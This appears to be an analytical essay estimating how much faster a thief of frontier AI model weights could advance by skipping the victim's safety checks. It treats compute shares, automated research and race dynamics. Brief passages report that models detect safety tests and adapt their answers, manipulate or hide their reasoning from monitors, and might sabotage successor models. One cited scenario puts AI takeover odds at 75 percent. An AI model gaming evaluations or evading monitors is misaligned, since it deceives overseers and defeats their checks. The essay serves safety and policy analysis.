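The evidence for *R* comes mostly from release dates, which show the overall pace of research fairly well but not the length of any single delay. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came out 126 days apart, and Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 came out 186 days apart. A generation of 5.5 months, or 167 days, falls between those two gaps. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026)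 assumes that a new training run alone takes about three months, which would leave two months for experiments. The earlier estimates use a shorter loop of 120 days, but the length of *R* matters little.

With these inputs, the thief needs 5 × √0.9, or about 4.7 months, per generation and the victim needs 5.5, so the thief is about 1.16 times as fast. The thief saves 23 days per generation, 15 by skipping the gates and 8 by using the freed computing power.

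If λ is 1, the freed computing power counts for more, so the thief needs 4.5 months and saves 30 days. If it loses two weeks to false results and accidents, the saving falls from 30 days to 16, or from 23 to 9 if λ is 0.5.

### The break-even compute share

A thief with less computing power than its victim can still keep up, as long as skipping safety work makes up the difference. To find the point where it exactly keeps pace, set *L* to zero and make the two generations equally long:

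*R* × (1 − *s*)^λ / *c*^λ = *R* + *G*

Solving for *c* gives the break-even compute share:

break-even share = (1 − *s*) × (*R* / (*R* + *G*))^(1/λ)

In the example, the thief needs 0.9 × (5/5.5)², or about 74 percent, of the victim's computing power. It needs 10 percent less because the victim uses that share for safety work, and less still because the thief has 5.5 months to do work that takes the victim 5.

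A higher λ helps a thief with plenty of chips and hurts one that is short of them. At λ = 1, a thief with equal resources saves a week more than at the lower value, but the break-even share rises to 82 percent because each missing chip causes a longer delay. Losses also raise the break-even share, and with two weeks of them the thief needs 89 percent of the victim's computing power at either value of λ.

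These shares refer to the victim's research computing power, not its total computing power. In Gan's main scenario, a developer uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers. A thief without customers could then break even with about 41 percent of the victim's total (74 percent of the remaining 55 percent). Comparing the two sides' total computing power would therefore make the thief look weaker than it is.

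A thief with half of the victim's research computing power takes 6.7 months per generation even if it skips every gate, spends nothing on safety and loses nothing by doing so. It therefore falls 37 days further behind with each generation. If it did all of the victim's safety work, it would need 7.6 months. Skipping that work saves it 26 days, slightly more than it saves an equal thief, but the lack of computing power slows it by far more than that. At λ = 1, the thief with half the computing power needs nine months.

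Larger gates change this only at the extreme. If the victim lost 46 days to gates in every generation, which is the high estimate based on OpenAI's summer, the break-even share would fall to 53 percent. It would drop below half, to 47 percent, only if the victim also spent 20 percent of its computing power on safety.

The formula also assumes that the thief has as many good researchers as the victim, which favors the thief. Epoch AI notes that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and guesses that the richest labs probably have the best researchers.

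### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as in the example, where the thief saves 23 days. Most of the ranges come from the estimates in earlier sections. The low end for *s*, 1 percent, comes from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), which estimated that proposed American safety laws would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training. A thief could drop much more safety work than that estimate covers, so 1 percent is a floor.

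| Input changed | Range | Days saved per generation |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | 2 to 6 months | 18 to 25 |
| λ | 0.45 to 1 | 22 to 30 |
| *s* | 1% to 20% | 16 to 31 |
| *L* | 6 to 33 days | 17 to −10 |
| *G* | 1 to 46 days | 9 to 54 |
| *c* | 1 to 0.5 | 23 to −37 |

Computing power matters most, and more than the table suggests, since many plausible thieves have far less than half as much as a frontier developer. The gates come next, because a day at a gate delays the victim by a whole day, while diverting a chip to safety work loses only part of the progress that chip would have made. An analyst with limited time should therefore find out how many chips the thief has and whether the victim's training pauses will recur, rather than look for a better figure for *s*, which would hardly change the answer.

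Moonshot's expectations give some idea of how strongly the pace of research depends on chips. Sources told The Business Times that without the chips it uses abroad, the company would expect to need at least a year between major releases, instead of the usual six months. Under the formula, if that time doubles, Moonshot would have lost three quarters of its computing power if λ is 0.5, or half if λ is 1. Moonshot hasn't said what share of its computing power it rents abroad, so we can't determine λ from this.

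### Three generations, with losses

In the example, *L* stays the same from one generation to the next. The earlier estimates had it growing, as the thief came to depend on models it had trained itself. Putting those estimates together for a 120-day loop and a thief with equal resources gives the following net gains, in days:

| Victim and generation | Gates and pauses skipped | Chips and staff freed | Losses | Net gain |
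|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first | 13 | 11 | 6 | 18 |
| OpenAI, third, no safety work | 13 | 11 | 33 | −9 |
| OpenAI, third, useful checks kept | 13 | 11 | 18 | 6 |
| Anthropic, first | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Anthropic, third, no safety work | 6 | 11 | 33 | −16 |
| Anthropic, third, useful checks kept | 6 | 11 | 18 | −1 |

In the first generation, a thief that steals from OpenAI takes 102 days to finish what takes OpenAI 120. By the third, a thief that has dropped all safety work is slower than OpenAI. If its gain in the second generation is halfway between those of the first and third, the thief is about two weeks ahead after all three. Multiplying the first generation's 18-day gain by three would instead give a lead of 54 days.

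The losses are the least reliable numbers in the table. If each false research result wasted twice the effort spent on it, rather than five times, the second row would show a gain of two days instead of a loss of nine. Even then, the large first-generation gain does not last. A sensible thief would start adding its own checks once it was training successors, and would then save perhaps a week per generation or nothing.

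### Mistakes that inflate the gain

The easiest way to greatly overstate the saving is to count release delays. If we add to *G* the 42 days that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement, the saving in the example rises from 23 days to 65. A thief with equal computing power that started six months behind would then seem to catch up in three generations, when it would really need eight.

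Another mistake is to count a one-off pause in every generation, and the error grows with the length of the projection. An analyst who assumes that OpenAI's two-week summer pause recurs in each of eight generations will estimate that the thief gains 112 days instead of 14. The extra 98 days are more than half of a six-month lead. OpenAI may well pause again, so the best approach is to multiply the length of the pause by the chance of a similar one in a given generation.

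Analysts can also overstate the saving by adding up the durations of tasks that ran at the same time. Counting a full day for each of the dozen or so assessments in Anthropic's 24-hour review would add 11 days to *G* and raise the saving from 23 days to 34.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese developers offer the best public evidence on what it means to follow the frontier with fewer chips. They also show what a thief would be trying to close. (The comparison does not assume that any of them has stolen a model.)

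Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a gap of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a model released only four months earlier.

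Moonshot's Kimi K3 then made the gap look smaller. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests. A joint evaluation by the British and American government testers, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), still found K3 well behind in hacking. It achieved the most serious kind of exploit in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The testers did not convert this difference into months.

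Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as having "closed almost completely", and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent. Neither description helps here, because a 3 percent difference in scores could take a few weeks or a year to close, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are.

Even when the gap is given in months, its size depends on the method. Developers release models in steps, so a Chinese model rarely has an American counterpart with exactly the same score. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing the Chinese model with the next American model above it gives a different gap from comparing it with the next one below. Fitting a smooth line through each country's results is probably better. Six months seems a fair central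 estimate, with a likely range of four to eight.

### Relative computing power

The gap in computing power is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, so the ratio of China's share to the American share is about 0.14. The ratio between individual companies can be even lower. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

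Smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of China's total, but Epoch AI's estimates of their number range from 290,000 to 1.6 million (counted in units of Nvidia's H100 chip). The estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A national share also differs from *c*. Epoch AI points out that frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use only a small part of the world's AI chips. A government that pooled a large part of its country's chips in one project could therefore give it much more than 14 percent of a single American developer's computing power. This is the most plausible way for a Chinese thief to exceed the break-even share. An ordinary Chinese company would fall far short of it.

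The table shows what the formula implies for thieves of different sizes, with λ at 0.5 and no losses.

| Thief's share of the victim's research computing power | Thief's generation | Change against the victim, per generation | Effect on a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.7 months | Gains 23 days | Closes in 8 generations |
| 90% | 5.0 months | Gains 15 days | Closes in 12 generations |
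| 74% | 5.5 months | None | Never closes |
| 50% | 6.7 months | Loses 37 days | Doubles in 5 generations |
| 14% | 12.7 months | Loses 7.2 months | Doubles in 1 generation |

Eight generations take the best-equipped thief a little over three years. It would need six generations to close a four-month lead and 11 to close an eight-month lead. If it lost two weeks per generation because it skipped safety work, it would need about 20 generations, or almost nine years, to close a six-month lead.

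By comparison, stealing the newest weights could erase most of a six-month lead in a day. The theft therefore gains the thief about as much time as skipping safety work for eight generations. The thief's later work mainly determines whether it keeps up. It would be six months behind again after five generations if it had half the victim's computing power, or before finishing its first successor to the stolen model if it had 14 percent.

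### Why the formula may be too hard on followers

Chinese developers have done better than the formula predicts. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power should need 15 months per generation even without safety work, and the gap behind the leader should have grown by nearly two years between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. The actual gap stayed at around seven months on average.

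This is partly because followers get help from the leader. They can copy its ideas, hire its staff and train their models on answers from the leader's better models, which is called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several, without closing it. If the factor were three, a developer with 14 percent of the leader's computing power would work as if it had 42 percent, and its generation would take 7.3 months.

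This help depends on having a leader to follow, and the leader can restrict it. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One source told The Business Times that this was partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. A thief with the weights could distil the stolen model freely. But once it had caught up, it would have nothing better to learn from unless it stole again.

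The steady gap also suggests that computing power may determine how far behind a developer is, rather than how quickly it falls behind. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, freeing 10 percent of its computing power would give a thief a one-time gain of 17 to 33 days. Only the time saved by skipping gates would then add up from one generation to the next, and a thief with equal computing power would need 10 or 11 generations to close a six-month lead, rather than the eight in the table.

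Today's gap is a poor guide to what would happen if American developers slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that policymakers need to know the size of the gap during such a slowdown. The formula gives a rough answer for a thief that ignores the slowdown. A thief with half the victim's computing power would keep pace once the victim's gates took 52 days per generation, not much more than in the high estimate for OpenAI. A thief with 14 percent would keep pace only if the gates took almost eight months.

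## Repeating the estimate when AI systems do the research

If AI systems took over most of the research, a model generation might take weeks instead of months. Safety checks might not speed up as much, because some depend on people or on experience with the model in use. Half a month of checks adds 10% to a research period of five months, but 50% to a period of one month. Automation could therefore make skipping safety work far more valuable to the thief, unless the victim's safety work speeds up too.

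### The formula with one month of research

Suppose AI systems cut *R*, the time for research and training, from five months to one. The other inputs stay the same, and the thief again loses nothing by skipping safety work.

If the gates still take half a month, the victim needs 1.5 months per generation and the thief needs about 0.95, a saving of 37 percent. The thief could then keep pace using only 40 percent of the victim's research computing power. If the gates shrink to one day, the thief saves about 8 percent and needs 84 percent of the victim's computing power to keep pace.

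| Research and training | Time saved, half-month gates | Break-even share | Time saved, one-day gates | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 14% | 74% | 6% | 89% |
| 2.5 months | 21% | 63% | 6% | 88% |
| 1 month | 37% | 40% | 8% | 84% |
| About a week | 68% | 10% | 16% | 70% |

The thief saves fewer days per generation when research is faster. With half-month gates, the saving is 23 days when research takes five months and 17 when it takes one. But 17 days out of 46 is a much larger advantage than 23 out of 167, and the thief gets it several times as often.

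The last row is an extreme case. Once research takes about a week and the gates take two, the formula implies that even a thief with 14 percent of the victim's computing power, roughly China's level relative to the United States, would move ahead.

These break-even shares are probably too low, because automation also changes λ. A thief with half the chips can still employ as many human researchers, but when AI does the research, half the chips means half the researchers as well as half the experiments, so λ rises to 1 in Greenblatt's equation.

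At λ = 1 and with half-month gates, the thief saves 40 percent of the time each generation takes, but its break-even share rises from 40 to 60 percent. A thief with half the victim's chips would gain about five days per generation at λ = 0.5 and lose about nine at λ = 1. Both results are much better for the thief than losing 37 days per generation, as it does at the human pace.

### How far automation has gone

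Cutting five months to one is a fivefold speed-up, and the public evidence suggests that developers are well short of that. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on how the company's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its people worked.

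OpenAI also announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it achieves in that time, so 3.1 agent-workdays is not a speed multiplier. Four agents that each spend two hours trying the same fix add up to one agent-workday, even if three of them fail. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of research output for every human day, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that it measures total running time, not productivity equivalent to a human's.

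If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI's labour would have grown from 1 to 4.1 units. By Greenblatt's equation, research with the same chips would then be roughly 2.2 times as fast. If an agent-workday were worth a fifth of a human one, research would be only about 1.3 times as fast. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which value is closer, and the true one may lie outside this range.

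People also still do the work hardest to automate. Over the six months to August, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

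For example, if agents did 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, but these bottlenecks kept the other 20 percent from speeding up, the whole project would take 28 percent of its old time, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the speed-up could not exceed five times.

Some of the growth in OpenAI's research activity may not come from agents. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's available computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. AI use was also uneven among researchers, with the median researcher using more than $600 worth a day at public prices and those at the 90th percentile using more than $7,000.

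Anthropic tracks a measure closer to the one used in the formula. Reaching its threshold of two years of progress in one year would cut *R* from 5 months to 2.5. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April and acknowledged the model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research.

In its 1 September assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model was still well below the company's human researchers and engineers. It also found that the model's effect on the pace of internal research was in line with current trends, and METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

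Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of new models, disputed Anthropic's treatment of automated research in the system card for Mythos 5.2. The heading of that part of his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes the words "we are being gaslit". Anthropic has an interest in finding that its models have not crossed a threshold that would require more precautions, so outside measurements are especially valuable. METR published one on 5 November, four days before Anthropic released the model (Slashdot, *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models*, 2026).

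Launch dates suggest a shorter interval between model generations than the five months assumed for 2025. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September (84 days later) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (69 days after that). Some of these versions may come from further training of the same underlying model rather than being full generations. If they are all full generations, the 2.5-month row of the table may already describe 2026 better than the five-month row.

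### Safety work that could speed up

AI systems already do a good part of the checking. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview relied on automated audits, which a developer can run in parallel if it has enough chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where auditing agents look for misbehaviour alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

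AI systems may also take over security work. OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". It already uses its own models to test the barriers around its training environments by attacking them. A developer that relied on such models could test a new barrier overnight instead of waiting for a team of human attackers.

Repairs could also become quicker. Much of the time OpenAI lost in 2026 went to moving work into safer environments, which is largely software engineering. OpenAI staff report that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Agents that can do these repairs can probably help rebuild sandboxes too.

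More automation also means more use. The three million sessions needed to catch a one-in-a-million failure take a month at 100,000 sessions a day, but three days at a million a day. A developer whose agents do most of the research would find rare problems sooner, although in live use rather than before it.

The most ambitious hope is that AI will do the alignment research itself. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes this case in *An Alien Mind*. He points out that advances in alignment and monitoring have usually come with general progress in AI. Training on human feedback, for example, was key to the first AI assistants. OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but has prioritized automating AI research and alignment research, which it considers more urgent.

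### Safety work that may stay slow

Anthropic's short review was weakest on very long sessions. If failures appear only after a model has worked for several days, the gate has to last at least that long, unless the model itself works faster.

Running more tests helps less if the model can detect that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI's newer models often can, and that they may then give the answers evaluators expect. Small inconsistencies in a simulated environment can reveal a test. A million test sessions with the same flaw would mostly show how the model behaves when it detects a test, so someone has to make the tests more realistic first.

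Faster computers don't reduce the time human approval takes. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for approving large training runs. Several senior managers, such as the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety documents, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would also answer for the quality of those documents in their performance reviews, which would give them a reason to read carefully.

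If the managers read in parallel and need two days, the reading adds less than 2 percent to five months of research but almost 7 percent to one month. They could have an AI system summarise the documents, but then the safety of the run would depend partly on that system, and the managers would have to decide how far to trust it.

Trust is the harder problem, because a main source of evidence about models is becoming less reliable. Monitors look for signs of bad intentions in a model's visible reasoning, and Pachocki gives several reasons this works less well than it used to. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to train those messages directly. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

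Outside testers have found the same trend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. This finding matters because it comes from the institute's own testing of frontier models before release, and the institute has no models to sell.

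If visible reasoning stops being good evidence, a developer has to find other evidence or accept more risk. Other evidence might take little time to gather. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that read a model's internal activity, and such a monitor could be as fast as the model. But nobody has shown that it could replace visible reasoning for the most capable models.

Pachocki therefore expects progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". He also thinks that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In the formula, *G* would grow while *R* shrinks. If research and the gates each took one month, the thief would save 53 percent of the time each generation takes and could keep pace using about 23 percent of the victim's computing power, or 45 percent at λ = 1.

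Developers may also move more checks into the research loop. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices for managing them. Catching up would require more gates, at least until developers automate them.

Pachocki's forecast deserves some weight because he helps decide when OpenAI's training runs start and stop, but he also wants slowdowns to become common. A developer under pressure from rivals might lower its standards instead of waiting. The gates would then stay short and the thief would gain little by skipping them, but the victim's models would be less safe.

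### A middle estimate for the gates

A gate of about five days seems a reasonable middle case for automated research. It allows one day for automated assessments like Anthropic's review, three days to watch long sessions, and one day for people to read the results and decide. The thief would then save about 18 percent of the time each generation takes. Its break-even share would be 66 percent at λ = 0.5 and 77 percent at λ = 1.

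This leaves out pauses after accidents. If a pause as long as either of OpenAI's in 2026 happened every second generation, it would more than double the five-day gate. Automated repairs might shorten such pauses, but more capable models might cause more of them. There is no good evidence on which effect would be larger.

The estimate also assumes that research stops while the gate is closed, but OpenAI's experience in August suggests that it continues. On 7 August the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to models of Astra's class for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers shifted chips to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline.

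That figure measures chips, not results, so the company may still have lost much progress. But it supports the earlier point that a developer can keep using its previous model during a review. If each new model makes research 25 percent faster, and the old model does the research during a 15-day review, the developer loses only three days of work. The thief's saving then falls from 37 percent to about 14 percent, no better than at the human pace.

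An analyst needs to know what a gate stops as well as how long it lasts. An agreement that stopped all large training runs for two weeks would usually slow developers more than a two-week review of one model, unless they had useful smaller experiments to run in the meantime.

### Five generations in a row

The estimate so far uses the same *R* for every generation. If each model speeds up the work on the next, *R* shrinks with each generation, and a gate of fixed length takes up a growing share of the cycle.

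Suppose the first generation takes 30 days of research and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, so the second takes 24 days, the third about 19 and the fifth about 12. The victim and the thief start at the same point with the same number of chips, and λ is 0.5. The thief skips all gates and finishes its fifth model on day 96. The table compares this with the victim's progress under different gates.

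| Victim's gates | Victim finishes its fifth model | Thief's lead, no losses | Thief's lead, with losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days every time | Day 176 | 80 days | 62 days |
| 15 days at first, then 20 percent shorter each time | Day 151 | 56 days | 37 days |
| 5 days every time | Day 126 | 30 days | 12 days |
| 1 day every time | Day 106 | 10 days | −8 days |

The last column takes the earlier estimates of the thief's losses and keeps them at the same share of research time. They are 5 percent of it in the first generation and 27.5 percent from the third onwards, or 18 days in total. (Rounding accounts for differences of a day.)

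With 15-day gates, the thief's 80-day lead is shorter than the 115 days it would gain over five generations at the human pace, but it amounts to more model generations. When the thief finishes its fifth model, the victim has finished two and is a third of the way through its third, so the thief is 2.7 generations ahead, compared with only 0.7 at the human pace.

Having fewer chips also matters less as research gets faster, if the gates stay at 15 days. At λ = 0.5, a thief with half the victim's chips would finish its fifth model 40 days before the victim, not counting losses. At λ = 1, the same thief would fall 14 days behind over the first three generations. After that, the gates would delay the victim more than the missing chips delayed the thief, so the thief would start to catch up and would pull ahead in the sixth generation.

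With five-day gates, that thief stays far behind. At λ = 1, it would finish its fifth model on day 182, nearly two months after the victim. So a weak thief can overtake a strong developer only if the developer's research becomes very fast while its checks stay slow. The developer has strong reason to prevent this by automating its checks or running them alongside other work.

The example also favors the thief because it assumes that the thief's models improve as quickly as the victim's, even without the victim's code and training data.

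### A research model the thief can't trust

Losses from poor alignment matter most when AI does the research, because people no longer catch the errors. At OpenAI, people still judge which results to pursue, and they step in during most long tasks. A thief that wanted to complete a model generation in a month could not have people check every result. It would have to rely on the model's own reports or on checks by other copies, which might share its faults.

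This could quickly use up the gain, as the earlier estimate of false results shows. Suppose again that each false result wastes five times the effort of an ordinary one. With 30 days of research and 15-day gates, the thief saves about 16.5 days per generation, but loses all of that if an extra 11 percent of its results are false. With one-day gates, it saves only 2.5 days, and an extra 1.7 percent of false results cancels the saving.

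Accidents also take up a larger share of the thief's time if cleaning up after them takes as long as before. An average of five days per generation for investigation and repair was 4 percent of a 120-day loop, but it is 17 percent of a 30-day one. The victim likewise loses a larger share of each loop to any work that doesn't speed up. The thief might also have to stop all its research, since it would need the agents that caused the accident to repair the damage.

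Errors can also spread from one model to the next. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace everything a misaligned model has contributed to, such as training data or scores for other models, so that they can undo the effects. If a thief without such records discovered a problem in its fourth model, it might not know whether the second or third had caused it. The safest remedy would be to start again from the stolen weights, and in the example above the thief would then lose 84 days of work.

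The alignment the thief inherits is also likely to weaken faster. Pachocki describes two common ways to make models behave well. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works in the average case but depends on whether training covered the kind of situation the model later faces. The other relies on good examples in pretraining, but a model that has to meet very hard objectives can learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts to fit the goal.

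A thief that trained five models in three months would put a lot of that pressure on the stolen model's alignment. The victim would do the same to its own models, but it would also keep renewing their alignment training. Deliberate sabotage is also a greater danger when AI systems do the research than when people do, because an AI that writes the code, runs the experiments and grades the results has more chances to shape its successor, with fewer people to notice.

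A sensible thief would therefore bring back some checks. If its own gates took five days per generation, its saving relative to a victim with 15-day gates would fall from 16.5 to 11.5 days. Relative to a victim whose gates also took five days, it would save only 1.5 days, by skipping the rest of the safety work.

### How fast research can go

Sceptics of very fast progress have good reasons to doubt that research and training could take only a month. Training runs take time however many agents plan them. If the three months Epoch AI assumes for a new run are a hard minimum, *R* can't fall below that. With *R* at three months and half-month gates, the thief would save 19 percent of the time each generation takes and would need 66 percent of the victim's computing power to keep pace.

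Developers could get around this limit with smaller runs or by training an existing model further, and the shorter intervals between launches in 2026 suggest they already do. But these methods may bring smaller improvements each time, and ten small improvements in a year may not add up to more than two large ones.

Chips may limit progress more than ideas do. Pachocki expects AI to drive its own development, but he describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made on the way to larger computers, and says progress on them tends to follow access to computing power. OpenAI also expects chips to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. If chips do limit progress more than ideas, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. The victim would then gain less from automation, and a thief with few chips would gain even less.

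Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. If this exactly cancelled the speed-up in the five-generation example, every generation would take 30 days of research. With 15-day gates and no losses, the thief would lead by 83 days after five generations, almost the same as before, because most of the lead comes from the five gates it skipped. But the lead would equal 1.8 generations instead of 2.7.

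The sceptics' case is strongest for the next year or two. OpenAI's own target for an automated researcher is March 2028, and companies often miss such targets, although AI has recently progressed faster than most forecasts. For a theft in 2027, rows two and three of the first table probably mark the plausible range, with the 2.5-month row more likely. After 2027, the thief's gain depends more on whether the victim's checks take one day or fifteen than on whether research takes two weeks or six.

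## How the victim's reaction changes the gain

The estimates so far assume that the victim keeps up its safety work whatever the thief does. If the victim dropped that work, a thief with equal computing power would gain no further advantage. If the victim became more careful, the thief would gain more with every generation, and even a thief with a fifth of the victim's chips might nearly keep pace.

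The victim can react only once it knows about the theft. Suppose each generation takes a month of research and safety gates add half a month, as in the automated example. An equally equipped thief that stays hidden for three generations is then about 50 days ahead, before subtracting its losses. If the victim drops its safety work at that point, the lead stops growing but doesn't shrink.

### Three reactions

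The table applies the cycle-time formula to that victim, which at first uses 10 percent of its computing power for safety. The exponent λ is 0.5 and the thief loses nothing by skipping safety work. The last three columns show how many days the thief gains or loses per generation.

| Victim's reaction | Victim's generation | Thief with equal chips | Thief with half the chips | Thief with a fifth |
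|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 1.50 months | Gains 17 | Gains 5 | Loses 19 |
| Drops all safety work | 0.95 months | 0 | Loses 12 | Loses 36 |
| Raises safety to half its computing power, same gates | 1.84 months | Gains 27 | Gains 15 | Loses 9 |

In the bottom row, the victim puts half of its computing power into safety, so the thief with half the chips has as much computing power for research as the victim does. Research takes both of them equally long, and the thief gains the 15 days that the victim spends at the gates.

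When research takes five months, the same reactions change the gain by more days. A thief with as many chips as the victim gains 23 days if the victim carries on as before and 75 if the victim raises its safety share to half. A thief with a fifth as many chips stays more than three months behind per generation in every case.

Dropping all safety work would expose the victim to the same false results and accidents as the thief, although it looks like the best reply in the table. Based on earlier estimates, these would waste 27.5 percent of research time by the third generation, lengthening the victim's cycle from 0.95 to about 1.2 months. If the victim instead kept its safety work and automated the checks to shorten the gates to five days, its cycle would take 1.16 months, which is slightly faster and much safer.

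A frightened victim might not do that calculation, or might not have the automated checks ready. *How to pace the US frontier*, written by AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives an example of how dangerous rushing could be. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automated coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and there is a 75 percent chance that AI systems irreversibly take over. Regulation based on safety cases lowers that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The numbers are only illustrative, but if they are even roughly right, a victim that gave up such precautions to save a few weeks would be making a very bad trade.

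### When neither side can see the other

In an online discussion of model theft, one participant described a case where the thief is much weaker than the victim but still frightens it into rushing. The victim has a model that can automate 90 percent of AI research. At full speed, the victim needs four months to build a significantly better model and another four to reach something close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The thief has the same model but a fifth of the victim's computing power, so each step would take it 20 months.

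Without the theft, the thief would need about 18 months to build a model as good as the victim's, and it is fairly certain to need at least 12. Adding five months after that 12-month minimum, the victim could count on 17 months. It could put half its computing power into safety, take 16 months over the two steps instead of eight, and still finish first. It would also have time to negotiate with its rival.

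After the theft, the victim can count on only five months before the thief might reach superintelligence. Neither side knows how hard the steps are. The victim expects each of its own steps to take two to eight months, but thinks the thief could take anywhere from five to 80 months to reach superintelligence. The thief is just as unsure about the victim, and neither can verify a promise such as "we will spend half our compute on safety". Each thinks the other could win and would itself rather take a large risk than lose, so both may rush.

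On the scenario's central numbers, the victim does not need to rush. The thief needs 40 months for the two steps, so a victim that spends half its computing power on safety still finishes two years earlier. The ranges somewhat overstate the danger that the thief finishes first, because a step that is easy for the thief will probably be easy for the victim too, and the victim has five times as many chips. To win, the thief would usually need a discovery that the victim missed. But a government that considered losing almost as bad as extinction might not accept even a 5 percent chance of losing.

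The scenario assumes that a fifth of the chips gives a fifth of the speed (λ = 1). At λ = 0.5, the thief would finish the two steps in about 18 months and the careful victim in about 11. The victim's margin would shrink from 24 months to less than seven.

The victim's speed advantage over a thief with less computing power almost disappears if generations are short and safety gates don't get shorter too. Suppose the victim devotes half its research inputs to safety, its research still takes one month, and its gates take half a month. The break-even share, the fraction of the victim's computing power a thief needs to keep pace, is then 0.5 × (1/1.5)², or about 22 percent. A thief with a fifth of the victim's computing power needs 1.58 months per generation against the victim's 1.5, so it falls behind by only two or three days per generation.

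This victim would need only 0.7 months of research if it did no safety work, so it is faster than the one in the table, whose break-even share is 27 percent. At λ = 1, which fits better when AI does the research, the faster victim's break-even share rises to 33 percent, and a thief with a fifth of its chips loses a month per generation. A victim could therefore be very careful without a weak thief gaining on it if chips determine the pace of research, but much less careful if chips matter only moderately.

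### Whether access to each other's models calms a race

Another participant doubted that theft makes a race worse. A country that suspects its rival has a decisive model, but can't steal it to check, may rush on suspicion alone. Their best guess was that the world would be more stable if the major nations could access each other's models.

The argument relies on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Suppose two equally matched rivals each see a 30 percent chance that the other is well ahead. Each invests more to be safe, notices the other doing the same, and invests more again. If each could count the other's weapons, they could stop increasing their investment.

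Theft might also give developers less reason to race. A developer gains little by getting ahead if its rival can copy the result almost immediately. Good security protects a lead, which gives every developer more reason to seek one.

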